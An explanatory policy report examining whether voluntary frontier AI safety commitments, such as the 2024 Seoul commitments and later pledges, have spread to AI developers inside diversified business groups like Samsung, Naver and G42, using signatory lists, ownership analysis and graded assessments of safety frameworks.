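# Will voluntary frontier safety commitments spread to AI developers inside diversified business groups?

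## What the safety commitments ask and what a business group is

Frontier safety commitments are public promises by developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to test their most capable models for severe risks, decide in advance how much risk is too much, and hold a model back if they cannot bring the risk down. They are a voluntary code that no law compels developers to join. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the first to write such policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, several companies began publishing them in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024.

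Some developers of advanced AI belong to diversified business groups, which are companies under common control that may also refine oil, sell insurance or run telephone networks. Examples include Samsung, LG and SK in South Korea, Reliance in India, and the companies around G42 in Abu Dhabi. It is unclear whether these developers will adopt the safety commitments that Western laboratories pioneered, and whether they will act on them if they do.

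Ownership may matter because it determines who decides to delay a model and who pays for the delay. At a stand-alone developer, the people who decide usually have most of their wealth at stake in the result. The owner of a business group may control the AI firm through several other companies, receive only a small share of its profits, and have other businesses that depend on government licences. These circumstances could make a group quicker to sign a pledge that officials favour and slower to spend money on keeping it, or they could have the opposite effect.

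### What the Seoul commitments require

The document that most developers have signed is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced it on 21 May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has included a longer list of signatories since February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, also has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

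The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the leading models of the day. A model that met this definition when the companies signed may fall well short of it two years later. On a strict reading, then, a developer that trails the leaders can sign the commitments without taking on any obligations for the models it sells. This matters for group-owned developers (AI developers that are members or divisions of a business group) because some of them build smaller models for their own phones, appliances and business customers.

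Eight numbered paragraphs set out the duties. Signatories first promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They then set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it, and check how close each model is to them. A threshold may refer to the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Signatories also explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of situations they would consider intolerable.

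Signatories describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour or tighter security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also set out a procedure for when a model reaches a threshold anyway. They may continue development and deployment only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the most demanding clause in the document, and the developer itself sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

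In the remaining paragraphs, signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to that work. They also promise to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking their work. Each signatory was to show its compliance by publishing a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks, on its thresholds, and on what it will do when a model reaches them.

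Signatories also affirm a list of existing good practices alongside the eight paragraphs. These include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), protecting model weights from theft by insiders, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and giving users tools to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

The commitments often refer to the "home government", meaning the government of the country where the signatory has its headquarters. Home governments may evaluate models, advise on thresholds and receive information that the company withholds from the public. Where a state or its rulers own a developer, the people who own it and the people meant to check it may be nearly the same. The commitments also have no clause on parent companies or sister firms, so Samsung Electronics' signature places no duty on any other Samsung company that trains or sells a model.

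### Signing, publishing and implementing

Adoption can mean three different things: signing the pledge, publishing a safety framework, or implementing that framework. Implementing it means running the tests, paying for the safeguards and, if necessary, delaying or cancelling a model.

Signing the commitments takes little more than a decision by senior management. Writing a safety framework takes staff time and gives outsiders a document against which to measure the company. Implementing the framework takes much more, because it uses computing power and engineers' time and delays releases for as long as the company builds frontier models. A firm that is short of money could therefore manage the first two and still fail at the third.

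Signing, publishing a framework and implementing it also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can check a signature against the government's list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what companies have published, separates signatories with a framework from those without one, though some cases are borderline. IBM, for example, had summarised its existing practices without issuing a framework for severe risks. METR adds that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. Implementation happens mostly inside the company, and outsiders see it only when the company reports on its tests or gives someone access.

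Adoption is symbolic when a company signs or publishes a safety commitment without changing its practice to match. This can happen even when the company signs in good faith, because it may then find that no department has the budget or authority to carry out the promise.

### What a business group is

The standard definition of a business group comes from *Business Groups in Emerging Markets* (Khanna and Yafeh, 2007). A business group is a set of legally independent firms that operate in several, often unrelated, industries and are bound together by persistent ties. These ties can be formal, such as shareholdings, or informal, such as kinship. Each member firm is called an affiliate. The large South Korean groups, typically controlled by a founding family, are known as chaebol.

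Unlike the divisions of the usual Western conglomerate, the affiliates of a business group are legally independent. *Business groups reconsidered* (Carney, Estrin and colleagues, 2017) describes the conglomerate as a single company whose head office directs a number of divisions. A group has no such unified hierarchy. Its affiliates have their own boards and often their own outside shareholders, and they coordinate through relatives in senior posts, loans, shareholdings and trade with one another. In South Korea, affiliates of large groups made 35% of their sales to companies in the same group, according to figures reported by 서 (2026) in *대기업 매출 35%가 계열사 간 거래…규제대상 회사 92%가 수의계약*. An AI affiliate in such a group may have sister firms as its main customers, and so face less pressure from outside buyers to show that its models are safe.

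Business groups were common in the twelve emerging markets for which Khanna and Yafeh assembled data on firms, mostly from the 1990s. Affiliates made up about a fifth of the firms in Chile, a third in India, half in South Korea and nearly two thirds in Indonesia. The median affiliate had 3.9 times the assets of the median independent firm in South Korea and 4.4 times in India. The samples for some countries are tiny (25 firms in Argentina, 40 in Turkey), so the shares for those countries are unreliable.

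Later counts depend heavily on the definition. In *Family Business Groups around the World*, Masulis, Pham and Zein counted only listed firms in groups controlled by a family or an individual. Using data mainly from 2002 on 28,635 firms in 45 countries, they found that on average 19% of a country's listed firms belonged to such groups, and over 40% in some emerging markets. In *The governance of company groups*, a working paper for the OECD, Sørensen defines a group as any companies linked by ownership or other means of control, and by this definition most listed companies belong to one. The family-group figure is closer to the subject here, although it leaves out state-linked groups.

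South Korea has the most current records, because its Fair Trade Commission designates large business groups every year and requires them to disclose their ownership. The threshold for designation is 5 trillion won in assets. Asia Business Daily's *The Era of 100 Large Business Groups Begins* reported that the commission designated 102 groups with 3,538 affiliates in 2026. It had designated 92 groups a year earlier.

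### Why groups form

Khanna and Yafeh ask why diversified groups dominate in much of the world when investors in the United States have tended to value diversified companies below focused ones. Their leading explanation is that groups make up for weak markets and courts. Where outside investors cannot easily judge or trust a new firm, a group can finance it with the profits of an older one. Economists call this movement of money between affiliates an internal capital market. Where trained managers and engineers are scarce, a group can train its own and move them between affiliates. Hyundai set up a group-wide training centre for technical staff, along with an applied research institute. Where courts enforce contracts slowly or corruptly, buying from a relative's company is safer than buying from a stranger. A well-known group name also gives customers and lenders some guarantee of a new venture's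 conduct.

An AI laboratory fits this account fairly well, because it needs a lot of capital and staff who are hard to find before it earns anything, and a group can supply both.

Khanna and Yafeh stress that the evidence for this explanation is mixed. If groups mainly filled gaps left by weak institutions, affiliates should do best where institutions are weakest, but there is no clear pattern of that kind across the twelve countries. They also did not find that affiliates insure one another more where financial markets are less developed. The head of Astra International, an Indonesian group, told an interviewer that it had bought up its supply chain to gain monopoly power, not because contracts were poorly enforced. Carney and colleagues describe a rival school, which regards groups as opaque structures that enrich their owners at the expense of other shareholders, workers and the state.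 They conclude that neither school explains all the facts, since some groups have outlived the conditions that produced them and become competitive abroad.

Governments helped many business groups get started. In South Korea, General Park's government controlled credit and foreign currency and gave the chaebol preferential access to both. In Indonesia, the Salim group, which had ties to President Suharto's family, grew with the help of government monopolies and licences. China's government encouraged groups to form and protected them from foreign competition. However, Khanna and Yafeh count Samsung among the groups that emerged with little or no official favour. Relations between mature groups and governments also vary widely, so a history of state support is weak evidence of how much influence officials have over a given group today.

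### Control rights and cash-flow rights

An owner's control rights in an affiliate are the share of votes the owner commands. The owner's cash-flow rights are the share of the affiliate's profits and losses that falls to the owner. The two are equal in a simple company with one class of shares, but they often differ in a business group.

Suppose a family owns 50% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 40% of an AI firm. The family decides how the holding company votes, so it commands 40% of the votes in the AI firm. If the AI firm's other shareholders are many and scattered, that will usually be enough to get its way. The family's share of the AI firm's profits is much smaller:

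cash-flow rights = 50% × 40% = 20%

control–ownership gap = 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points

If the AI firm forgoes $100 million by holding back a model, the family loses $20 million, the holding company's other investors lose $20 million, and the AI firm's outside shareholders lose $60 million. They share whatever the firm earns by releasing the model early in the same proportions.

The method follows Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, a study of 1,301 listed companies in East Asia. They measure control rights by the smallest stake in the chain of ownership, and cash-flow rights by multiplying all the stakes together. In their example, a family owns 11% of one firm, which owns 21% of a second. The family then has 11% of the control rights in the second firm and about 2% of the cash-flow rights.

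A chain of this kind is a pyramid, and each extra layer widens the gap between the owner's control and share of the cash flow. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, calculate that an owner with half the shares at each of three levels has full control of the bottom company with 12.5% of its cash flow. They also describe how a company can create this gap by issuing shares with unequal votes, and how affiliates can create it by holding shares in each other. If an owner has a stake *s* in each of two companies, and each company holds a stake *h* in the other, the owner controls both once *s* + *h* exceeds one half, but has a cash-flow share of only *s*/(1 − *h*). With *s* at 10% and *h* at 45%, the owner has 55% of the votes and about 18% of the cash flow.

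Real groups mix these devices, and Samsung has used both pyramids and cross-holdings. In September 2026, 김 (2026) reported in *대기업 총수일가 지분 3.5%인데 내부지분율 61.4%…공정위 "소유·지배 괴리* that Korean owner families directly held an average of 3.5% of their groups' shares, while families, affiliates and other insiders together held 61.4%. The difference between those figures shows how much of the families' control comes through other companies, but it overstates the gap between control and ownership, because families also have a claim on profits through the affiliates they partly own. At SK, the family's direct holding was 0.38% in 2025, the lowest of any group in Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Releases Status of Share Ownership in Publicly Disclosed Business* (2025).

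The person in control is often not on the affiliate's board either. Members of the owner family were directors at only 18.2% of affiliates in Korean groups with a controlling shareholder, according to Asia Business Daily's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless... Responsible Management Still Distant for Major Conglomerates* (2025). This complicates the Seoul commitments' requirement for clear responsibility. An affiliate can appoint a safety officer and a risk committee, but someone with no formal post there may still decide whether to accept a costly delay.

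### The developers and their owners

The table lists the main group-owned developers, followed by five that fit the definition only in part.

| Developer | Group and controlling owner | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | Samsung; Lee family | Family |
| LG AI Research | LG; Koo family | Family, through a holding company |
| SK Telecom | SK; Chey family | Family, through a holding company |
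| Reliance's AI businesses | Reliance; Ambani family | Family |
| Kakao | Kakao; founder Kim Beom-su | Founder-led |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi companies under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan | State-linked |
| Naver | Naver; founder Lee Hae-jin, with a small stake | Doubtful: founder-led, no classic controlling family |
| KT | KT; scattered shareholders | Doubtful: former state monopoly, no controlling family |
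| Alibaba | Alibaba; a partnership of senior managers | Doubtful: platform company with many businesses |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Comparison case: Western, founder-controlled |
| xAI | SpaceX; Elon Musk | Comparison case: Western, founder-led |

Naver and KT are both groups under Korean law, with numerous affiliates, and the Fair Trade Commission counts Naver among the groups with an owner. But this classification is a legal judgement about influence, and it can change. In 2026 the commission changed the retailer Coupang's designated controller from the company itself to its founder, after finding that the founder's brother had a senior role there, as MLex's *South Korea raises number of large business groups, changes Coupang 'same person'* (2026) reported. Neither Naver nor KT has a family that passes control of a pyramid from one generation to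 the next, so arguments about family owners apply to them only loosely.

Alibaba has the breadth of a business group, since it sells cloud computing, runs online shops and delivers parcels. But its businesses grew largely out of one internet platform, and it is not spread across unrelated industries the way Reliance and Samsung are.

Alphabet and SpaceX also run several businesses, but they are closer to conglomerates, since the parent owns most of its important units outright and its units have few outside shareholders. They still have a control–ownership gap. Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each, which give them about half the votes but a much smaller part of the equity. The two companies are useful for comparison because any difference between them and the Asian groups must come from something other than diversification or founder control alone.

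The label "emerging market" is also applied inconsistently. Khanna and Yafeh list South Korea as an emerging market, and the index provider MSCI has long done the same, but the International Monetary Fund classes it as an advanced economy. Much of the research on groups comes from South Korea in the 1990s, when its banks and courts were weaker than they are now. Findings from that period may therefore describe Reliance today better than they describe Samsung.

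## Which developers have signed and published

Three of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments are Asian developers that belong to a business group or closely resemble one: Samsung Electronics, Naver and G42. All three have published a safety framework, though Samsung's covers only AI running on its own devices. They all signed at the summit in May 2024, and none of the companies that joined later belonged to a business group.

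Governments and companies have since drawn up several other pledges. Those written in Seoul and Beijing brought in more Asian developers, but on easier terms. The pledges of late 2026 came from Washington, Paris and London, and the companies their organisers named include no Asian business group.

### The twenty Seoul signatories

Sixteen developers signed the commitments in May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that four more had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the follow-up summit in Paris: the chip maker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI. Signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by that summit.

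By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories to the voluntary commitments had published a frontier safety framework. METR's index for that month lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the frameworks, also covers twelve developers. The eight signatories that had not published one included 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi.

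IBM and Samsung fall in between. IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Samsung's framework deals only with on-device AI, meaning models small enough to run on a phone or an appliance without a data centre. It therefore leaves out any larger models that Samsung trains or runs elsewhere, which are closer to what the Seoul commitments cover.

Naver published early. METR's list, which appears to be in date order, places it fifth, ahead of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. G42 comes right after Meta. However, the list showed later revisions only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic has kept revising its policy in 2026, and METR now lists version 3.4, the fifth version since February. A revision can loosen a policy as well as tighten it, but a framework that stays the same while models change quickly may no longer guide decisions.

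The record for 2026 is patchier. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found no published framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. But another of the institute's grading sheets lists Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. That sheet omits Mistral, so it probably belongs to an earlier edition, and some of its entries rely on companies' survey answers. METR agrees with the 2026 index, so it is safer to count Z.ai among the companies that have not published.

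Alibaba Cloud is the only developer in the 2026 index with a parent that resembles an Asian business group. It has neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. The index does not grade Samsung, Naver or G42, so the table below shows their status as METR recorded it in December 2025.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. These companies are therefore no longer publishing purely voluntarily, which makes them a less useful benchmark for developers in Seoul or Abu Dhabi, who answer mainly to other governments.

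### Adoption by type of owner

| Type of owner | Seoul signatories | Published a safety framework | Without a full framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian business group, including the doubtful case of Naver | Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42 | 2 of 3 | Samsung (on-device AI only) |
| Government research institute | Technology Innovation Institute | 0 of 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Western comparison cases with several businesses and founder control | Google DeepMind, xAI | 2 of 2 | None |
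| Other large Western technology companies | Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | 4 of 5 | IBM (summary of practices only) |
| Western stand-alone developers | Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection AI, Magic, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 4 of 6 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI |
| Chinese stand-alone developers | Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI | 0 of 3 | Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| All | 20 | 12 of 20 | 8 |

Ten of the thirteen Western signatories (77%) have published a framework. Of the seven others, only Naver and G42 have. On these figures, belonging to a business group has not stopped developers from publishing, and outside the West, group-owned signatories have published at a higher rate than the rest.

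That comparison rests on seven developers, though. If two of the seven had published purely by chance, the probability that both would come from the three group-owned ones is:

3/7 × 2/6 = 1/7, or about 14%

Nationality would also explain the pattern, since three of the four signatories outside business groups are Chinese start-ups. The pattern also depends on how companies and frameworks are classified. If Naver does not count as a business group, one of two group-owned signatories has published, compared with one of the five others. If Samsung's on-device framework counts in full, all the group-owned signatories have published. With only seven signatories, these percentages cannot support a forecast.

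Comparing signatories from the same place is a little more informative. In South Korea, Naver published a full framework and Samsung did not. In Abu Dhabi, G42 published and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. Each pair shares a home government, so a general push from officials cannot by itself explain which signatories published.

The table also omits every developer that never signed. Nine of the developers introduced earlier belong, or nearly belong, to Asian business groups: Samsung, LG, SK Telecom, Reliance, Kakao, G42, Naver, KT and Alibaba. Three have signed. METR's index has no framework from the other six, but it concentrates on Seoul signatories and could have missed a policy that one of them wrote for another purpose.

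### Pledges in South Korea, China, India and Europe

On 22 May 2024, the day after the two host governments announced the Seoul commitments, South Korea's science minister presented a second document, the Seoul corporate pledge. Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* counts fourteen companies but names thirteen. Six of the thirteen were Korean: Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Naver, Kakao and KT. The others were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, IBM, Salesforce and Cohere.

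These companies promised to work more closely with AI safety research institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content, for example through watermarks. The newspaper's account mentions no risk thresholds, safety framework or promise to hold back a dangerous model, so a company could keep the pledge without delaying any product.

The two Seoul documents are useful to compare because companies signed them in the same week. All six Korean developers joined the easier pledge, but only Samsung and Naver also signed the harder one. The other four, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Kakao and KT, were still not on METR's list of Seoul signatories a year and a half later, so joining the easier pledge had not led them to sign the harder one by then. Perhaps nobody asked them to sign both.

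Chinese industry produced its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek. Sixteen of them had not signed the Seoul commitments. The seventeenth was presumably Zhipu, the only Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments by then.

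Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two are so similar, with identical wording in places. In both, companies promise to test their models for severe threats through red-teaming, to be open about their models' abilities and limits, and to set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese signatories accept more detailed duties on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and they promise suitable precautions for open-source projects. The Seoul text concentrates on thresholds and on what a company will do when a model reaches one. This is a large difference, because thresholds could force a company to delay or cancel a model. Singer suggests that China's government may have seen such limits as too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy and was trying to reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology industry.

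The state was also more closely involved in the Chinese pledge. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the effort, and a think tank under the same ministry announced it. The alliance's working groups had drawn up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to them. A developer that expects a voluntary pledge to become regulation has a good reason to sign early, even if it has no strong view of the contents. Its signature is then better evidence of its relations with the ministry than of its safety plans.

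Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI signed shortly before the summit. Neither had published a framework by December 2025, so all three Chinese signatories had signed but not published one.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Indian start-ups such as Sarvam AI joined large American developers in making voluntary commitments. These dealt with sharing anonymised data about how people use AI and with testing models in more languages. They had little to do with severe risks, so an Indian group could sign them without taking on any of the commitments in the Seoul text.

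The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models have to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but they need not publish it in full. Any company that offers general-purpose models in Europe can sign, so groups from emerging markets did not need an invitation. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Korean, Emirati, Indian or Chinese developer. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

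### The pledges of late 2026

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six American companies signed an AI safety agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, call the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These appear to be the same agreement, since the timing, number of companies and contents all match.

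The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Duball, they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to do the job, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it.

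The administration has since added dates. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies should have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing these dates are unclear.

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks. The agreement may change what they do, but it did not extend safety commitments to any new developer. There is no sign that the White House invited foreign companies.

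On 9 November 2026, French President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full wording. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also commit to a governance structure with clear responsibilities, enough resources and independent oversight. The governance commitment would be hard to keep in a group whose owner holds no post at the AI firm.

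The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. Five of the companies had already signed the Seoul commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. The five new signatories were Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs and Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. None of these five is part of a large Asian group. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. Bahrain is the only Gulf state on either list, and the governments of South Korea, India, China and the United Arab Emirates are on neither.

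*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that around fifty people took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign. The participants' names would show whether any Asian group took part, but the published lists name only those who endorsed the declaration. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, so a group that missed the meeting could still join.

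Britain followed on 4 December 2026 with the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September. They include caution at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits, and they leave regulation to others. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and mentions "other major technology companies". All six are Seoul signatories. The announcement has no full list of signatories, so an Asian group could be among the unnamed companies.

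### Invitations and the meaning of "frontier"

A list of signatories does not show whether a missing company refused to sign or was never asked. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, yet only Zhipu signed in May 2024. He adds that the others were not necessarily uninterested. Alibaba may have declined, or it may never have been invited, and these two possibilities have very different implications for how other groups would respond if asked.

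Host governments also tend to sign up companies from their own countries. Nearly half of the named members of the Seoul corporate pledge were Korean, every signatory of the Chinese commitments was Chinese, and all six companies in the White House agreement were American. The Korean figures are therefore hard to generalise from, because Samsung and Naver signed the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by their own government, where their absence would have been conspicuous. But G42 signed in Seoul although its government was not the host, and American companies signed in Paris although their government did not.

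A developer may also not have signed because it does not regard its models as frontier models, the only kind the Seoul text covers. Samsung's decision to write about on-device AI is consistent with that view. The absence of LG or SK from the list is therefore only weak evidence that the owners of business groups dislike safety commitments. Still, lacking a frontier model is not a complete excuse for publishing nothing. METR offers an example framework for developers whose models are still below the frontier, and a company that wanted to publish early could work from it.

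The capability gap may soon affect who writes the rules as well as who signs them. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body, provisionally named SAFA, according to the ZDNet Korea article *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* (김, 2026). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would work on common methods for testing frontier models and responding to accidents, which each company has so far handled on its own.

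The article mentions no Korean member, and its headline describes AI safety as an insiders' league in which those with the technology make the rules. Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told the newspaper that to take part in international discussions, the country must quickly acquire frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it. If the new body goes ahead without Korean groups, they may have to either adopt standards their competitors wrote or explain to foreign customers why they have not.

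## How well the pledges have been kept: graded assessments

Naver and G42 have both published safety frameworks. In a study that graded the quality of twelve frameworks, G42's scored 24%, higher than Google DeepMind's and Meta's, while Naver's scored 10%, the second lowest. Neither score measures whether the company follows its own framework.

Researchers have graded developers in three main ways. One study grades the wording of safety frameworks, another scores companies on public evidence that they kept an earlier pledge to the White House, and an index grades safety practice more broadly. Naver and G42 appear only in the study of wording, and Alibaba Cloud only in the index. Alibaba Cloud therefore provides the only graded evidence of how Asian groups behave, rather than what they write, and it is doubtful whether Alibaba counts as a business group.

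### The wording of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, graded each framework against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which it revised in March 2026. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it omits the practice and 100% if it commits to the practice to the highest possible standard. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, reducing them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones, so a company earns more for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it.

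The standard is high because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed serious hazards for decades. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion.

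G42 and Naver average 17%, compared with 19.5% for the ten Western companies. Two companies are too few for that difference to be meaningful, but the details of their scores are more useful.

G42 did well mainly because of governance, where it scored 38%, second only to Anthropic. It was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk, and it scored 90% for promising yearly outside audits, the best mark on that criterion. In the other three areas it was close to the median. If its governance score had been the median of 20% as well, its overall score would have been:

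(17% + 18% + 24% + 20%) / 4 ≈ 20%

Naver's profile is similar but weaker. It tied with OpenAI for the best mark on board oversight, at 90%, because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or its risk committee. It scored 8% or less in every area outside governance.

A large group may find governance the easiest part of a framework to write. According to the study, risk committees and internal auditors have a long history in industries such as banking, whereas good methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. A group that already has audit departments and committees can describe them without knowing much about dangerous models. The criterion on boards also omits a common problem in groups, which is that the person who controls the company may not sit on its board.

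Another reason to be careful with G42's result is that SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as disclosed in the study. People who know a marking scheme tend to write answers that fit it, so the score may reflect G42's choice of advisers more than its ownership.

The researchers graded only the text of the frameworks, and a company's practice can differ greatly from its text. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Conversely, a company with careful internal procedures but a thin public document would get a low mark. The researchers also checked whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is any good, so a company can earn marks for setting a threshold that is much too high to catch a dangerous model.

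This matters particularly for developers that trail the leaders. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that the study treats as frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Smaller companies may have written better provisions, but the researchers also suggest that companies behind the frontier face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to make. G42's strong document is consistent with either explanation.

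### Evidence on the White House pledge

A study of an older American pledge comes closer to measuring whether companies kept their promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming models, protecting model weights, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting publicly on models' limitations.

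Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got the point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

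The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments, so most of the pledge was achievable. Companies did worst by far on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere.

The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and the study gives no credit for undisclosed measures. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applies to them. The figures measure companies' visible conduct and cannot show whether the pledge caused it. A company that already red-teamed its models in 2022 would earn the same points as one that started because of the White House.

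Early signatories tended to score higher than late ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all 60% or more. All six signed in the first round, in July 2023, and they are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. This pattern suggests that a pledge may work less well once it spreads beyond the companies that started it. However, the early signatories were mostly the leading developers, with the largest safety teams and the most to report, and Apple had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff.

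The study covers no Asian group, but Apple is a useful parallel for Samsung because both put AI into their own phones. Apple came last even though it is not part of a diversified group. If Samsung did badly on a similar test, the reason could just as well be its device business as its ownership.

The White House pledge at first covered only models more powerful than the best then available. When the second round of companies signed in September 2023, the administration changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under that wording, a developer behind the frontier would have obligations as soon as it improved on its own best model, whereas under the Seoul commitments it might have none.

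### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 covers practice, documents, research and public conduct. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts looked at evidence on 37 indicators and gave nine companies letter grades in six areas. The institute converted the grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

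Risk assessment is the part of the index closest to implementation, because it covers tests that companies have run on their main models rather than promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. The reviewers found that no company had run controlled experiments on whether its current flagship model makes people more capable of causing harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff had been using the model before outside testers finished their work. Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F, because the reviewers found little to assess.

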